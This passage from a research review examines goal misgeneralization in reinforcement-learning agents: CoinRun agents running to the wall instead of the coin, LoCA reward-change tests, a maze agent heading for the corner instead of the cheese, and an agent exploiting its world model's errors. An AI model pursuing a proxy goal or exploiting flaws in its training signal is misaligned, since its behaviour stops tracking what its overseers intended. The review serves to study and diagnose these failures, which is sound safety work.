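The CoinRun scores are compatible with a proxy goal. New levels from the same generator have different obstacles, but the coin is still at the right-hand end, so an agent that runs to the wall scores as well as one that looks for the coin. The rise from 0.64 to 0.73 could equally come from improvement in either behavior.

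An agent that skilfully pursued the wall instead of the coin would still earn full reward in all these levels, so that goal can't explain the drop from 0.98 to 0.64. The drop must be mostly capability failure, such as dying or getting stuck. This test can therefore detect lost competence in CoinRun but not pursuit of the wall, the best-known wrong goal.

Training on more levels made MuZero more competent on new ones. Its average score on new levels was 0.07 with 10 training levels per game, 0.29 with 100, 0.50 with 500 and 0.68 with an unlimited supply, while its score on training levels stayed between 0.71 and 0.73. The results for 10 and 100 levels come from one run each. Diverse training levels are one of Langosco and colleagues' preconditions for goal misgeneralization, and this diversity does not train the agent to pursue the coin rather than the wall.

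Anand and colleagues attribute MuZero's poor results in a few games to its learned model. They argue that its planner must have been relying on bad predictions, because MuZero did far worse than Q-learning in those games and recovered when it was also trained to reconstruct images. Their final scores clearly show this pattern in FruitBot, where Q-learning scored 0.69 on new levels, MuZero 0.31 and MuZero with reconstruction 0.57. The results in Chaser fit less well. MuZero scored 0.24, well below the 0.68 of the Q-learning agent that learned a model without planning, but adding reconstruction didn't change MuZero's score, while adding the contrastive task raised it to 0.89.

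They also trained a separate decoder to redraw the screen from the model's internal state, without letting it change that state, to see what the state contained. In Chaser, plain MuZero's state showed the exact position of the player's character at the current step, but not several steps ahead. With the reconstruction task, the model kept track of the character. This supports the theoretical worry that a model trained only on rewards, values and actions can lose important objects. Plain MuZero lost the character even though its position affects reward in every level, so a coin that always sits beside a wall could be even easier to lose. However, the evidence consists of example images from two games, and nobody checked whether the missing object caused the wrong action.

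### MuZero on new robot tasks

Anand and colleagues also tested MuZero on Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the simplest benchmark, the arm had to reach a goal position, push an object to it, or pick up an object and place it there, with goal positions that had not appeared in training. MuZero succeeded every time, and Q-learning succeeded in at least 97.5% of attempts at each task. An agent that always went to one place would have failed, so both had learned to use the goal's position. That position had varied during training, unlike the coin's position in the usual CoinRun levels.

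Results were much weaker when the task itself was new. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks but only 26.5% at new ones, compared with 85.2% and 6.8% for Q-learning. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 77.2% of attempts at those tasks and 17.7% at new ones. Image reconstruction made little difference, and the other self-supervised objectives lowered the success rate on new tasks.

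The robot may have failed some attempts by skilfully performing an old task, but the success rates don't show whether it did. This wouldn't count as goal misgeneralization, because the robot had not trained on the new tasks' reward functions. It also had to work out the new task from images and recent rewards.

Anand and colleagues suggest three causes but didn't test them separately. The model had seen mostly behaviour that served the old tasks, its internal state may have emphasized features that mattered for those tasks, and the agent may have explored too little to discover the new reward. Ten million further training steps raised MuZero's success on the new tasks to 94.1% after the 10-task training and 76.7% after the 45-task training. Q-learning reached 78.1% after the 45-task training, so planning gave no lasting advantage there.

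### Dreamer and TD-MPC with altered images

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct recent comparison of Dreamer and TD-MPC under a distribution shift, one that changes only what the agent sees. The agents trained on clean images and were tested, without further training, under seven kinds of visual distraction, including changed backgrounds and lighting. The tests covered six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as making a two-legged figure walk, and four robot manipulation tasks from Robosuite, such as opening a door. Each agent had ten training runs.

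VIGOR is also the name of the paper's remedy. The method slightly shifts every image in a training batch, then overlays half of them with further visual disturbance. One added loss trains the dynamics model to predict the same future states from a disturbed image as from one that was only shifted. Another keeps the encoder's outputs for the two versions of an image close together.

| Agent | Learned world model | Average return, Control Suite | Average return, Robosuite |
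|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | none | 626.1 | 41.0 |
| SRM | none | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | yes | 777.6 | 131.8 |
| DreamerV3 | yes | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | yes | 767.8 | 98.1 |

Park and colleagues describe the fault in two stages. First, an altered image leads the encoder to output an unfamiliar internal state. The dynamics model then predicts each later state from the one before, so the error grows over the planning horizon. They argue that agents without a world model avoid the second stage.

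The first stage is close to certain, because the distractions left the physics and the reward unchanged, and if the encoder had ignored them, every later part would have received its usual input. The contribution of the second stage is harder to establish. Park and colleagues retrained their agent without the dynamics loss, the encoder loss or both, using two tasks from each collection. On Robosuite, the agent kept 46% of its score without the dynamics loss, 88% without the encoder loss and 33% without either. On the Control Suite, where the shifts were milder, it kept 89%, 93% and 76%. They conclude that the dynamics model matters most when the shift is severe.

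This evidence doesn't isolate the dynamics model, because the dynamics loss starts from an encoded image and so trains the encoder as well. Removing that loss leaves both parts less robust. The comparison therefore shows which training signal helps more, but not which part of an ordinary TD-MPC2 agent turns a strange image into a bad action. Park and colleagues also plotted the states that three agents predicted for the walking figure as the background colour changed. VIGOR's states stayed close together, while TD-MPC2's were scattered. But predictions that start from wrongly encoded states would be scattered even if the dynamics model added no further error.

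Dreamer's results also complicate the explanation. A trained DreamerV3 agent doesn't look ahead before acting, so errors can't grow over a planning horizon, although its recurrent memory can carry an error from one real step to the next. DreamerV3 still scored far below the version with VIGOR. DrQ-v2, which has no world model, scored about the same as TD-MPC2 under the distractions. TD-MPC2's results do give some support to Park and colleagues' view, because it learned faster and reached higher returns than DrQ-v2 on clean Robosuite images, so its returns fell further under the distractions.

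These results cannot distinguish a wrong goal from lost competence, because the main measure is total reward. An agent that falls over and one that walks steadily in the wrong direction can both earn little. Lost competence is the simpler explanation, because the tasks had no identified proxy goal that changing the background would separate from the intended one.

*Dream to Generalize* (2025) had already run a similar test, training a Dreamer-type agent, Dr. G, on simple backgrounds and testing it on complex ones. On Park and colleagues' wider set of distractions, Dr. G scored 623.7 on the Control Suite and 54.0 on Robosuite, slightly below DreamerV3 without any protection. Dr. G builds on an older version of Dreamer, which may account for some of the difference. Park and colleagues found that rotated camera views remained difficult for VIGOR, and they leave changes in dynamics and tasks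 to future work.

### Dreamer with obstacles in new places

Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, moved objects instead of changing their appearance. They trained four DreamerV3 agents to fly a simulated four-rotor drone past five upright panels to a target, using depth images and the drone's own position and speed. One agent trained on a single layout of panels, another on five fixed layouts, a third on random layouts with the panels spread evenly over the space, and a fourth on random layouts with each panel placed independently. Each agent then flew 200 episodes in each of these four types of layout and in a harder one with ten obstacles.

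The table's last column gives the world model's error in predicting depth images for the independent random layouts. Zanatta and colleagues measured this error before reinforcement learning, which changed the world model further.

| Training layouts | Success, own layouts | Success, independent random layouts | Success, ten obstacles | Prediction error, independent random layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
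| one fixed | 99.5% | 75.0% | 54.5% | 3.07 |
| five fixed | 88.5% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 3.56 |
| random, evenly spread | 92.5% | 89.5% | 72.0% | 2.50 |
| random, independent | 88.0% | 88.0% | 67.0% | 1.47 |

This test partly separates the two kinds of failure, because Zanatta and colleagues counted crashes and timeouts separately. A drone that flew skilfully to the wrong place and stayed there would run out of time, but timeouts never exceeded 1% of episodes. With ten obstacles, the agent trained on a single layout crashed in 44.5% of episodes and timed out in 1%. The crashes are capability failures, unless some drones hit an obstacle on the way to a wrong destination. A wrong destination is unlikely, because the start and target changed between training episodes even in the fixed layout.

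The agent may have learned a different kind of shortcut. In a single layout, avoiding the places where panels usually stand works as well as avoiding the panels visible in the depth image. Zanatta and colleagues conclude that the policy overfitted to the fixed layout. This shortcut causes crashes when the panels move, but it concerns how the agent reaches the target, so it doesn't give the agent a different goal.

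The study attributes the failure to a lack of variety in the training data and doesn't trace it to one part of the agent. Prediction error was a poor guide to success in its results. In the independent random layouts, the agent trained on five layouts had the worst initial predictions and the highest success rate. With ten obstacles, too, the agent with the best predictions did not have the highest success rate. The study tested its PPO agents only on the layouts they had trained on, so it can't show whether a world model made the drones more or less robust.

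On a real drone, the agent trained on one layout failed all three flights through an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects, while the other three agents completed all of theirs. Another test repeatedly cut off the sensors for five seconds at a time, leaving the policy with only the world model's predictions. The drone flew 24.7 metres without a collision, 76% of that distance on predictions alone. The prediction error rose from 0.030 in the first half-second of each gap to 0.048 at the end. A world model can therefore remain accurate enough to act on for several seconds, at least in a corridor similar to those used in training.

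### When an agent exploits errors in its model

A model's average error can also be misleading because an agent doesn't sample its model's predictions evenly. Training in imagination rewards any behaviour that scores well there, even if only because the model is wrong. A planner has the same bias. In each of six rounds, TD-MPC2's planner compares 512 action sequences and keeps the 64 with the highest predicted scores. Even if the model is right on average, the sequences it overrates are more likely to be among those 64.

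An early example is the agent in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which learned to dodge fireballs in a video game by practising entirely inside its world model. It found ways of moving that stopped the model from producing fireballs but didn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the model harder to exploit by raising the "temperature", a setting that makes its predictions more random. A moderate increase improved the agent's scores in the real game, although its scores inside the model fell.

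In this case the agent was still trying to survive, but it failed because its movements didn't have the effect that its dynamics model predicted. An observer who didn't know about the imagined game might have seen the agent moving purposefully to no benefit and suspected that it had a new goal. Running the same policy in both the model and the real game made the cause clear. The same comparison could help diagnose suspected goal misgeneralization. If an agent reaches the coin in the model but misses it in the real game, the cause may be an error in the dynamics model rather than a wrong goal.

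### The mismatch between TD-MPC's planner and its policy

TD-MPC agents have a further weakness in the critic, which arises because two different policies are involved in training it. The planner chooses the actions that the agent carries out, but the critic learns the value of following the policy prior. *TD-M(PC)²* traces how this can inflate the critic's estimates:

1. The agent carries out the planner's actions, so its stored experience consists mostly of them.
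2. To train the critic on a stored step, the agent adds the observed reward to the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. That estimate assumes the action the policy prior would take there.
3. If the planner rarely takes that action, the critic has little data about it and may greatly overestimate its value.
4. The policy prior learns to choose actions with high estimates, which moves it towards the overestimated ones.
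5. The inflated estimates become training targets for earlier states and spread backwards. Because the planner keeps doing something else, real experience doesn't correct them.

A small example in the paper shows why the error can last. An agent moves through six states, two of which end the episode, and its critic overrates the worse ending. When the agent starts on the left, looking one step ahead is enough to find the better ending, worth 10, so it never visits the worse one and never discovers the mistake. An agent that followed its critic without looking ahead would have gone straight to the worse ending and corrected the estimate. When the planning agent starts on the right, the uncorrected estimate leads it to the worse ending.

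The paper measures the error by comparing TD-MPC2's estimates at the start of an episode with the average return over 100 episodes played by the policy prior without the planner. The overestimate was 15% for a one-legged hopper with 4 action dimensions, 231% for a trotting dog with 36, and 746% and 2,159% for two tasks with a 61-dimensional humanoid. The complete agent may have fallen short of the estimates by less, because it acts with the planner, which usually does better than the policy prior. A very low return for the policy prior also makes the percentage larger.

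Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, found the same mismatch by comparing performance. TD-MPC2's policy prior did about as well as its planner when controlling a two-legged figure, the simplest of three running tasks. In the other two, with a dog and a humanoid, the planner did well but the policy prior barely improved. They therefore trained the policy to imitate the planner. Their agent, BMPC, solved seven difficult movement tasks in an average of 90,000 steps, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

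In a further experiment in the same study, Wang, Guo and colleagues first used the imitating policy only to suggest actions to the planner, while the critic continued to learn from the old policy. Performance didn't improve, but it did when the critic learned from the imitating policy instead. In the two tasks tested, running with the dog and with the humanoid, the old policy therefore hurt performance mainly through its effect on the critic, rather than through bad suggestions to the planner.

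*TD-M(PC)²* proposes a milder remedy, which still trains the policy to choose actions with high estimated value but also rewards it for choosing actions that the planner has taken. This greatly reduced the overestimates, and average performance across the humanoid tasks more than doubled. A version that only imitated the planner did nearly as well in the two tasks where it was tested.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) seems to report the opposite error. When BMPC's much stronger policy controlled the running dog, TD-MPC2's critic underestimated the returns. Training with the planner made these errors much smaller but didn't remove them. Both findings can be true because they compare the critic's predictions with the returns of different policies. For example, if the policy prior earns 100, the critic predicts 300 and a stronger policy earns 800, the critic overestimates the return of its own policy and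 underestimates that of the stronger one.

All these measurements come from the tasks on which the agents trained. They cover how well an agent runs or walks, with no competing goal, so they aren't evidence of goal misgeneralization. But they are a reason to trust one protection against it less. In the corridor with the coin at cell 2 and a two-step horizon, the planner took the coin because going left scored 9.00 and going right scored 5.90, all of which came from the critic. If the critic's outputs were 53% higher, going right would score 9.03, and the agent would move away from a coin that its reward model had predicted correctly. An overestimate of 15% wouldn't change the choice, but one of 231% is more than enough to change it.

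Inflated value estimates would make a coin beyond the horizon harder to find only if the critic overrated states near the wall more than states near the coin. The published figures cover only the starts of episodes, so they don't show how the error varies within a level. Researchers would have to measure that in levels where the coin has moved.

### Planners that imagine unreachable targets

Some planning agents choose a state that would be useful to reach and then try to get there, instead of comparing sequences of individual actions. Mingde Zhao's thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, examines what happens when the learned generator that proposes these target states suggests some that the agent can't reach, as it may in an unfamiliar environment. Zhao found that most agents pursue these targets anyway, often behaving erratically, and he calls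 this "delusional planning".

He distinguishes permanently impossible targets from temporarily impossible ones. For example, the agent can never stand inside a wall, but it can get past a locked door once it has the key. His remedy is a second learned component, the feasibility evaluator, which estimates whether the agent can reach a proposed target from its current state. The planner can then reject an unreachable target before acting on it.

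The evaluator learns from pairs of states, a starting state and a target. Some pairs come from hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent later reached in past experience as if it had been the target. Because the agent reached all of these targets, the evaluator also needs other training data that includes impossible ones.

Zhao reports that adding an evaluator significantly improves the performance of several kinds of planning agent. Four of his eight experiments use agents that plan before each action, and there the evaluator rejects impossible targets. Two use agents that plan only to improve their training, and there it rejects updates that would destabilize learning. The other two test whether the evaluator's estimates are correct when a target covers several states. Zhao also adapts the evaluator to DreamerV2.

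The thesis connects this fault to goal misgeneralization, but an evaluator would reject a wrong goal only in some cases. Suppose the generator in the corridor agent has learned to propose "standing on the coin at cell 10". If the coin is moved to cell 2, that state can't occur, and a good evaluator would reject it. If the generator instead proposes "standing at cell 10", the target is reachable, so the evaluator would correctly accept it and the agent would run to the wall. Even in the first case, an evaluator trained only in levels with the coin at cell 10 might accept the impossible target, because every such target in its training data was reachable.

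## Experiments that change the reward in one region

Most of the tests described so far changed the images, the obstacles or the levels and left the reward alone. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test changes only the reward, in one region of the environment, and then measures whether the agent changes its behaviour everywhere else. An agent that fails may still be pursuing a goal that used to be right, and researchers can investigate which of its parts preserved that goal.

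### How the test works

The idea comes from behavioural neuroscience, which distinguishes two ways of making decisions. A habitual, or model-free, system repeats actions that led to reward in the past, while a deliberative, or model-based, system predicts the outcome of each available action. For example, someone who hears that their usual supermarket has closed can use deliberation to choose another shop without making the trip first. Neuroscientists tell the two systems apart by behaviour, for instance with a two-step choice task that Daw and colleagues gave to human volunteers in 2011.

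For artificial agents, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test with two terminals, which are places that end the episode. Terminal T1 pays 4, terminal T2 pays 2, and nothing else pays. Around T1 lies a zone that the agent can't leave once it has entered. The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment until it performs well.
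2. T1's reward falls to 1. The agent now starts every episode inside the zone, so it experiences the new reward but sees nothing outside the zone.
3. The agent trains from everywhere again, with T1 still paying 1.

The grid version uses a discount factor of 0.97, so in phase 1 T1 is the better destination unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than T2. After the change, T2 has the same advantage over T1. By the end of phase 2, the agent has had the chance to learn both rewards and the way to both terminals. If it uses its model to revise its plans, it should therefore head for T2 from almost everywhere outside the zone, although it hasn't been near T2 since phase 1.

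van Seijen and colleagues measured success during phase 3. They paused training at regular intervals, started the agent about midway between the terminals and recorded the fraction f of episodes in which it reached T2 in time. The LoCA regret adds up the shortfalls,

$$\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is the number of training steps between two tests. An agent that heads for T2 from the start of phase 3 has a regret of 0. An agent that fails every test for 2,000 steps and then always succeeds has a regret of 2,000.

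### MuZero on a hill

van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a variant of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and the car reached T2 by coming almost to rest at the bottom. MuZero's regret was 2,240 in the best of six settings and between 2,460 and 6,120 in the others. Sarsa(λ), a method that learns action values without a model, had a regret of 7,300. Doubling MuZero's search from 50 to 100 simulations made little difference.

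The critic is a plausible cause. Both terminals were roughly 80 to 120 steps from the test positions, so a search of 50 simulations, which can extend at most 50 steps, couldn't reach the changed reward. The choice of direction therefore depended on the policy prior and the critic, as it did in the corridor with a coin beyond the horizon.

MuZero's lower regret doesn't show how much its model helped, because the agent can visit every region again in phase 3, where even an agent without a model will eventually relearn the task. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues that regret can support only a yes-or-no judgment of whether an agent is adaptive. Its improved test compares the agent's average return with the best possible return in every phase. An agent counts as adaptive if it comes close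 to the best return in both phase 1 and phase 2. If it fails in phase 1, the test doesn't classify it. Phase 3 is used only to check whether the agent can learn the changed task at all.

### Three agents that differ in one detail

Wan and colleagues first compared three simple agents on a grid where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. Each agent kept a table of values, with one entry per cell, and a learned model of transitions and rewards. It used the model to update one value after every step. The agents differed only in which value they updated and how far ahead the model predicted:

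- Agent A had a one-step model and updated a randomly chosen cell.
- Agent B had a one-step model and updated the cell it was standing in.
- Agent C had a two-step model and updated a randomly chosen cell.

All three learned equally well in phase 1, but only agent A adapted in phase 2.

Agent B's model was correct, but its values were out of date. In phase 2, it stood only in cells inside the zone, so it updated only those. A cell just outside the zone, three steps from T1, still has its old value of 4 × 0.97², or 3.76. Its neighbour towards T1 is inside the zone and has a new value of 0.97, while its neighbour away from T1 still has its old value of 3.65. Ignoring random moves, the agent steps from this cell away from T1, then turns round again because the old values there are higher towards T1.

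Agent C's fault was in its model. A two-step model predicts where the agent will be after two steps, given only the first action, so its predictions assume that the second action follows the policy that produced the data. By the end of phase 1, that policy usually headed for T1. After a first step towards T2, the model therefore mostly predicts that the agent will turn round and return to where it began. As a result, the model predicts almost no way to reach T2 from most of the grid, and phase 2 provides no data from outside the zone to correct the model.

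Neither fault showed in Phase 1, because the agent was still visiting every region and the policy that shaped the two-step model was also the right policy for that phase. Updating the current cell therefore eventually updated every cell. In an earlier experiment, van Seijen and colleagues had found that models tied to a policy could speed up ordinary learning. Lengthening the model's prediction from one step to five reduced the regret on an unprepared task from 42,980 to 34,510 but raised the LoCA regret from 1,680 to 34,770.

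Agents B and C mostly moved back and forth in phase 2 and earned nothing. Sarsa(λ) did better because it still went to T1 and collected a reward of 1. It competently pursued an outdated goal, whereas the two agents with models showed capability failures. This difference is visible in the scores because T1, T2 and wandering all give different rewards.

### What DreamerV2 predicted

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated arm with two joints, which the agents saw only as images. The agents earned reward for every step the arm's tip spent on either of two targets, T1 and a second target in the opposite corner. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the tip couldn't leave the area around T1 once it had entered.

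Both agents learned from a replay buffer large enough to store all their past experience. In one version of the experiment, the researchers kept the buffer's contents between phases. In the other, they emptied it at each change of phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. Neither agent adapted in phase 2 in either version.

To see why, they mapped the reward that DreamerV2's reward model predicted for each position of the arm. When they kept the old data, the model overestimated the reward at T1 in both phase 2 and phase 3. When they emptied the buffer, its prediction for T1 was correct by the end of phase 2, but its predictions for everywhere else were wrong. It had no recent data from outside the zone, and the network had lost what it had learned about those places, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

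A later study, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), found that DreamerV2 with a large replay buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, where the true reward was 1. With a small buffer it predicted about 1 but had forgotten the reward of T2. A model that averaged equal numbers of old rewards of 4 and new rewards of 1 would predict 2.5. Such a model would predict a higher reward at T1 than at T2 whenever more than a third of its T1 examples were old.

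When DreamerV2 kept its old data, it stayed at the poorer target, T1, throughout phase 3, although it could now reach both targets. It still didn't switch when Wan and colleagues made that phase much longer. New examples should gradually have outweighed the old ones, so stale data may not be the whole explanation. The agent could also have stayed at T1 because its actor had stopped exploring, but the experiment didn't separate this effect from that of stale data.

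Emptying the buffer can also limit the training of Dreamer's actor and critic, even with a perfect reward model. Dreamer starts its imagined sequences from stored states, so if those states all lie inside a zone with no exit, the actor and critic are never trained outside it. But PlaNet, which has neither an actor nor a critic, failed in the same way and had similar errors in its reward maps, so a faulty world model is probably enough to cause the failure.

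### Assigning the faults to parts

Wan and colleagues describe four failure modes. The assignment to parts in the table follows from how each agent works.

| Failure mode | Part at fault | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The agent updates values only for states it visits | critic | agent B; probably MuZero |
| The model's predictions depend on the old policy | dynamics model, and the reward model if it adds up several steps | agent C |
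| Old data remain in the replay buffer | training data, which then mislead the reward model | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with a full buffer |
| The network forgets after the buffer is emptied | training data and network, which leave the reward model wrong outside the zone | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with an emptied buffer |

MuZero's critic may adapt poorly because it trains partly on value estimates saved during earlier play. In phase 2, the estimates for states outside the zone still date from when T1 gave a reward of 4. Training on them keeps pulling the critic toward the old values, even if the reward model has learned the new reward. Wan and colleagues inferred this from the algorithm and didn't run MuZero. Running MuZero Reanalyze, which recomputes old targets, would be a natural test of this explanation.

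To study the two replay problems, Wan and colleagues compared two versions of Dyna, a method that trains its value estimates on steps generated by a learned model. One version used a linear model whose features each respond to only a small region, so learning about T1 hardly affected its predictions elsewhere. This agent came close to the best return in phase 2, even when half of its actions were replaced by random ones. The other version used neural networks and didn't adapt at any buffer size they tried. The linear agent's success shows that an agent that plans with a learned model can pass the test. The neural version had difficulty changing one prediction while preserving the others.

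### Forgetting only what is out of date

An ordinary replay buffer discards its oldest data first, wherever they came from. In phase 2, it therefore fills up with data from the zone around T1 and loses everything else. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed the rule so that, once a neighbourhood is full, each new example from it replaces the oldest one there. New experience at T1 then replaces the old rewards of 4, while the data about T2 remain.

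The buffer needs a measure of which states are neighbours. Before the main training, a network learns from random movement to give similar codes to states that are one action apart and different codes to other states. The distance between two codes determines whether one example can replace another.

With this buffer, a neural Dyna agent came close to the best return in phase 2 on Mountain Car and on a small grid world. It stored about 30,000 examples on Mountain Car, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer, and about 25,600 in the grid world, compared with 1.8 million. In the grid world, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers did well for a while in phase 2, when new examples outnumbered old ones at T1 but some data about T2 remained. Their performance declined as the data about T2 disappeared.

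The same change made PlaNet and DreamerV2 adaptive on the arm task, and DreamerV2's prediction for T1 fell to about 1. For these agents, the change deletes outdated rewards from the buffer but keeps the old sequences of images and actions, so the dynamics model can still learn from those sequences. The repair is therefore fairly specific to the reward model, though it also changes which states the agent samples for training.

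Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the model as well as the data. Their agent groups states by reward, and it consistently found three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. The simplest version trains a separate model for each group and needs three times the memory and computing time. A more efficient version uses one world model with three separate reward outputs and needs about as much memory and computing time as the ordinary agent.

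When a classifier detects an unfamiliar reward, the agent deletes the old data for that group. The version that needs less computation then freezes the encoder, the dynamics model and the other reward outputs, and retrains only the output for T1. Both versions adapted faster than agents with the local-forgetting buffer. They still adapted faster when Alver and colleagues added random noise to every reward, and when they also made the zone around T1 slippery in phase 2.

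In the LoCA experiment closest to component replacement, the agent corrected one part of the reward model, left the encoder and dynamics model unchanged, and retrained its behaviour with the corrected model. It succeeded, so the unchanged encoder and dynamics model were good enough for it to find the way to T2. The comparison is imperfect because the agent also sampled the three groups equally when it updated its values, which an ordinary agent doesn't do.

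Both repairs were tested under favourable conditions. Random movement was enough to explore these tasks, and on the arm task a target was only about 25 actions away on average. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer distances may also require better planning. Grouping states by reward is particularly well suited to a test with three reward levels.

### Newer agents

No LoCA test of DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 or TD-MPC2 appears to have been published by October 2026. Alver and colleagues cite the first three versions of Dreamer but don't say which one they ran, and they took their settings from the earlier DreamerV2 experiments. The review *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still bases its discussion of LoCA on Wan and colleagues' results. It concludes that learning a model and searching with it don't guarantee that an agent will revise the right predictions,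 and notes that the test covers only a narrow change of reward in episodic tasks.

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) tests a related problem in DreamerV3 by changing the physics instead of the reward. It doubles gravity or halves the motor strength of a simulated walking figure. An agent that kept its old data averaged a return of 256 under doubled gravity after the first 30,000 frames, and 173 with weakened motors. An agent that kept only its latest 10,000 examples averaged 459 and 467, respectively. Discarding data hurt performance under a milder increase in gravity, where the agent that kept everything recovered to about 900 and the other levelled off at about 716.

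Discarding all the old data can work in this setting because the agent continues to practise the whole task, but in LoCA it would remove the only data about T2. The evidence is also limited to one task and three runs from the same trained agent. Yang attributes the slow recovery to stale data, but a third agent, which relearned its dynamics model from scratch, eventually did almost as well as the one that discarded data. It is unclear from the description whether this third agent kept its old data. If it did, stale data can't fully explain why the first agent failed to recover.

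*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* traced forgetting to the actor in a setting where each task kept its reward, so the old data remained valid. After DreamerV3 learned four small grid tasks in turn, its reward model still distinguished success from failure on the forgotten task with 99% to 106% of its original sharpness, but the agent's return on that task had dropped to between 0.25 and 0.51. Further reinforcement learning inside the frozen world model did not reliably restore the skill in any of three runs, while imitating the best imagined attempts restored it in all three.

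### An outdated goal and a proxy goal

A LoCA agent that keeps going to T1 resembles the CoinRun agent that runs to the wall, because both move competently towards something that is no longer the best source of reward. But T1 was the intended goal in phase 1, and the training data clearly distinguished it from T2. The LoCA agent fails to revise a belief that was correct before the reward changed. The CoinRun agent had a fixed reward and ambiguous training data, and it had no chance to learn during the test.

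Success or failure in LoCA is therefore weak evidence about goal misgeneralization. An agent that succeeds with local forgetting or partial models could still learn to value the wall, because neither method adds levels in which the coin and wall are apart. An agent that fails because it is slow to revise its goals may have learned the right goal initially.

The results are more relevant to what happens if a misgeneralizing agent keeps learning after its first mistake. As in the corridor with the pit, reaching a wall without a coin would give the agent a corrective example, but its behaviour elsewhere would change only if the new information spread. In a MuZero agent, stored value targets from earlier levels could continue to assign a high value to reaching the wall. If an agent saw only the ends of levels for a long time, its network might lose what it had learned about the earlier parts.

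Old data would probably cause less trouble in CoinRun than in LoCA. In LoCA, the reward at the same place changed from 4 to 1, so old and new examples contradict each other. In CoinRun, a wall with a coin beside it gives a reward of 10 and a wall without one gives 0, and both remain true. A reward model that receives information about the coin can fit both kinds of example, and the old ones help it do so. The examples conflict only if the encoder has dropped the coin from the internal state. The reward model would then average the two rewards, and deleting the old examples would hide the encoder's fault without fixing it.

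## What probes and interventions inside the networks show

An agent that runs past a coin may not represent the coin internally, or it may represent the coin and go elsewhere anyway. To tell these faults apart, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers its units output as it processes an input.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small, usually linear model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. For example, a probe might predict the coin's horizontal position from the encoder's output. If its predictions are accurate on new inputs, the activations contain that information.

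The probe might have computed the answer itself, so researchers compare it with probes trained on raw images, on the activations of an untrained network or with shuffled labels. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control with shuffled targets, so 100% means that the activations did not improve the prediction. In studies of goal misgeneralization, a probe trained only on levels with the coin beside the wall can predict the coin's position from the wall's, so researchers also have to test it in levels where the two are apart.

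Even a sound probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares versions of a world model that an agent uses to plan how to push a T-shaped block. A linear probe recovered the state about equally well from four of the versions, explaining 89% or 90% of its variance, but the agent's success rate with those four ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

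In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations while it processes an input and observe the effect on its output. They can add a vector to the activations or copy in activations from a different input (activation patching). If they replace the activations for a coin in one place with those for a coin in another, the agent might head for the second place. Because the image hasn't changed, nothing else in it, such as the wall, could explain the new behaviour. An intervention is therefore stronger evidence of cause than a probe. It can still mislead because a large enough change may disrupt any network, so a good experiment also tries random changes of the same size.

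### Two goals in a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of a misgeneralizing agent's internals. It draws on 15 maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained with PPO. Each network trained with the cheese on a random free square within a block in the top right of the maze, and the block grew from 1 by 1 for the first network to 15 by 15 for the last. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues mainly studied the network with the 5 by 5 block, which had trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. They tested it under a distribution shift, with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

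In 5,239 test mazes, the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner at a square where the routes to them split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Mini and colleagues could predict the outcome in 82.4% of mazes from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the square where the routes split, and the number of steps from the cheese to that square. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when these distances were greater. The straight-line distance between the cheese and the split improved the prediction even after accounting for the number of steps, although an efficient route-finder would use only the number of steps. They suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it, but they are less confident about the effect of straight-line distance than about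 the effect of steps.

To find out how the network represents the cheese's location, the researchers examined a layer about halfway through it. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. By inspection, they identified eleven channels with high activations at the cheese's location. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. The most likely action where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely, but not only, through the cheese's location.

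A broader measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over all the squares of 30 mazes, replacing the activations changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. For eleven other randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues say they would have expected a larger difference if the channels depended only on the cheese. The average also doesn't show where the changes occur, and changes at a few decisive squares matter more than changes at many squares with only one sensible way forward.

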